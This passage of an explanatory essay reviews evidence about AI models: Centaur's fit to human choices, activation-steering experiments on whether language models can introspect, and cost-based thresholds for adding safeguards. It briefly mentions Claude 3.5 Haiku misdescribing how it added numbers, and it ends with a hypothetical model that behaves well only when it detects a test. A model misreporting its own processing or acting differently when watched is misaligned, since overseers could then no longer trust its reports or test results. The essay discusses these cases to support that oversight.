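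The researchers gave five general-purpose models information about the task's rewards, without training them on human choices. They then measured how much probability each model gave to what a person chose. The last column below converts their average scores into a typical probability:

| Predictor | Average score (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
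| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Best of the five models | 0.54 | 58% |
| Worst of the five models | 0.58 | 56% |
| Established cognitive model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without Centaur's training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |

Centaur still did best, and four of the five models were significantly worse by an approximate test. The comparison is also rough because Da Pelo and colleagues couldn't get the models' probabilities directly. They instead asked for each choice 150 times and counted the answers. They used a setting meant to produce the same answer every time, so the counts may be a poor measure of the probabilities the models would assign.

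When the researchers withheld information about the current round's reward from two of the models, both scored close to guessing. Much of their fit had therefore come from being given that information. This supports the researchers' point that a model can score well without choosing as people do, but it doesn't show how Centaur chooses.

Da Pelo and colleagues go further and deny that Centaur has two mechanisms that psychologists think people use in this task. One is learning from each reward, which they rule out because Centaur's weights don't change during the task. But a model could use the record of earlier rounds in its prompt to keep a running estimate of each alien's value in its activations. The other is combining the rockets' usual destinations with the value of each planet, which they reject without examining the activations for it. Centaur is public, so researchers could look for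 both mechanisms and intervene on whatever they found.

Behaviour can also provide better evidence than an average score. Suppose a rocket that usually flies to one planet makes a rare trip to another, and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats what worked will choose the same rocket again, while one who considers where the rockets usually go will switch to the rocket that usually flies to the planet with the treasure. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, recommend concentrating on such cases, where rival theories predict different choices, and comparing several models to see which features are needed to match human behaviour.

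Centaur's developers reported that it reproduced the human mixture of these two strategies, which is better evidence that it resembles people than its overall fit is. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found evidence against this resemblance. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. So far, there is good evidence that Centaur predicts people's choices but weak evidence that it explains how they make them.

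### Planting a thought

Some claims are by definition partly about the inside of a model. A model's statement that it is thinking about bread is a report of its own state only if the model has such a state and that state helped to cause the statement. The words alone can't establish either condition. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a sensible account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it had actually added them in a different way.

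*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment, first published in 2025, that controlled a model's internal state. To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might plant a "thought", and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The pattern was added to the model's activations while it answered.

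At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the planted concept about 20% of the time. The standard Claude models reported no planted thoughts in 100 trials where none had been planted. To count as a success, the model had to report the thought before it mentioned the word. Otherwise it could have inferred the thought from its own writing, for example by noticing that it kept writing about bread.

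Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. The state must affect the report through the model's internal processing, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state *as* a state of its own, so a state that only makes it more likely to say "bread" isn't enough. The experiment gives only indirect evidence that this last condition is met.

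In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large public models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most favourable layers, the models detected a planted concept in 54% and 32% of usable trials, but never named the right one in more than 14%. "Apple" accounted for three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses. This suggests that the models could detect that something was unusual without identifying it.

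Some of the detections may have come from a tendency to say yes. At one setting with a high detection rate, Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It agreed 16% of the time that someone was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen detected planted thoughts more often than it made either of these errors at that layer, so the tendency doesn't explain all of the detections.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added trials in which they prompted the model to be obsessed with a concept without changing its activations. Two public models that had reproduced Anthropic's result often reported a planted thought in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish these trials from ones where their activations had been changed. They may have been detecting anything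 odd, whatever its source.

Even a model that could tell them apart might not be introspecting. The three researchers imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. The rule would often be right, but it wouldn't represent a thought as a thought. They conclude that claims of introspection in this strong sense need evidence about the mechanism as well as better behavioural tests.

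*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides some evidence of how a model detects disturbances. In Gemma 3 27B, features in earlier layers respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that normally make the model answer "No". The model uses largely separate mechanisms to name the concept. These findings fit well with Lederman and Mahowald's results and support the modest claim that the model can detect a disturbance. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion, that models process information about their internal states and regulate whether to report it before they answer.

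The Gemma study also shows that a first score can greatly understate what a model can do. Gemma detected only 10.8% of concepts planted at one strength. When the researchers removed a direction in its activations associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, but false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. In another experiment, training a single added vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts left out of that training, without increasing false alarms.

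Denials can mislead as well. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that models' probabilities often reflected a planted concept that the models denied in their written answers. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers planted a state associated with pain in a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still decode it where the model formed its answer. With training, the model could name the state without error, but none of the ways of asking made it report the state much more often than in control trials. The model's failure to report the state was therefore poor evidence that the state was absent, though the experiment doesn't show that the model felt pain.

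### The cost of being wrong

People who agree on the evidence may still need different amounts of it before they act. Suppose overlooking a dangerous ability would be 50 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards. A developer who wants to minimise the expected loss should add safeguards if the probability that the model has the ability is above 1 in 51, about 2%. A firm deciding whether to let a model run its payroll unchecked might consider trusting an unreliable model nine times as bad as rejecting a reliable one. It should then wait until the probability that the model is reliable enough exceeds 90%.

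If there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain ability, a developer who considers the ability dangerous should act as if the model might have it, and a firm that needs the ability shouldn't rely on the model. Neither decision establishes whether the model has the ability. A developer who adds safeguards at 2% should still say that the model probably lacks the ability. A laboratory that reports no evidence of a dangerous ability after brief testing may be telling the truth, but its report isn't a good reason to remove the safeguards.

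Wrongly accepting or rejecting the other claims can also cause problems. A researcher who wrongly believes that Centaur thinks as people do might use it in place of human participants and draw false conclusions about them, but wrongly dismissing it may mean missing a useful source of hypotheses. Operators may overlook an unreported fault if they trust a model's reports about itself, or miss a true warning if they ignore all of them. They can reduce both risks by treating such a report as a reason to investigate.

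Internal evidence is most worth gathering when it could change a decision. If a model has already carried out a dangerous attack in a test, finding the circuit responsible won't remove the need for safeguards. But if a model has passed every test of good behaviour and is about to work unsupervised, evidence that it behaves well only because it detects signs of a test would be a strong reason to stop the deployment.
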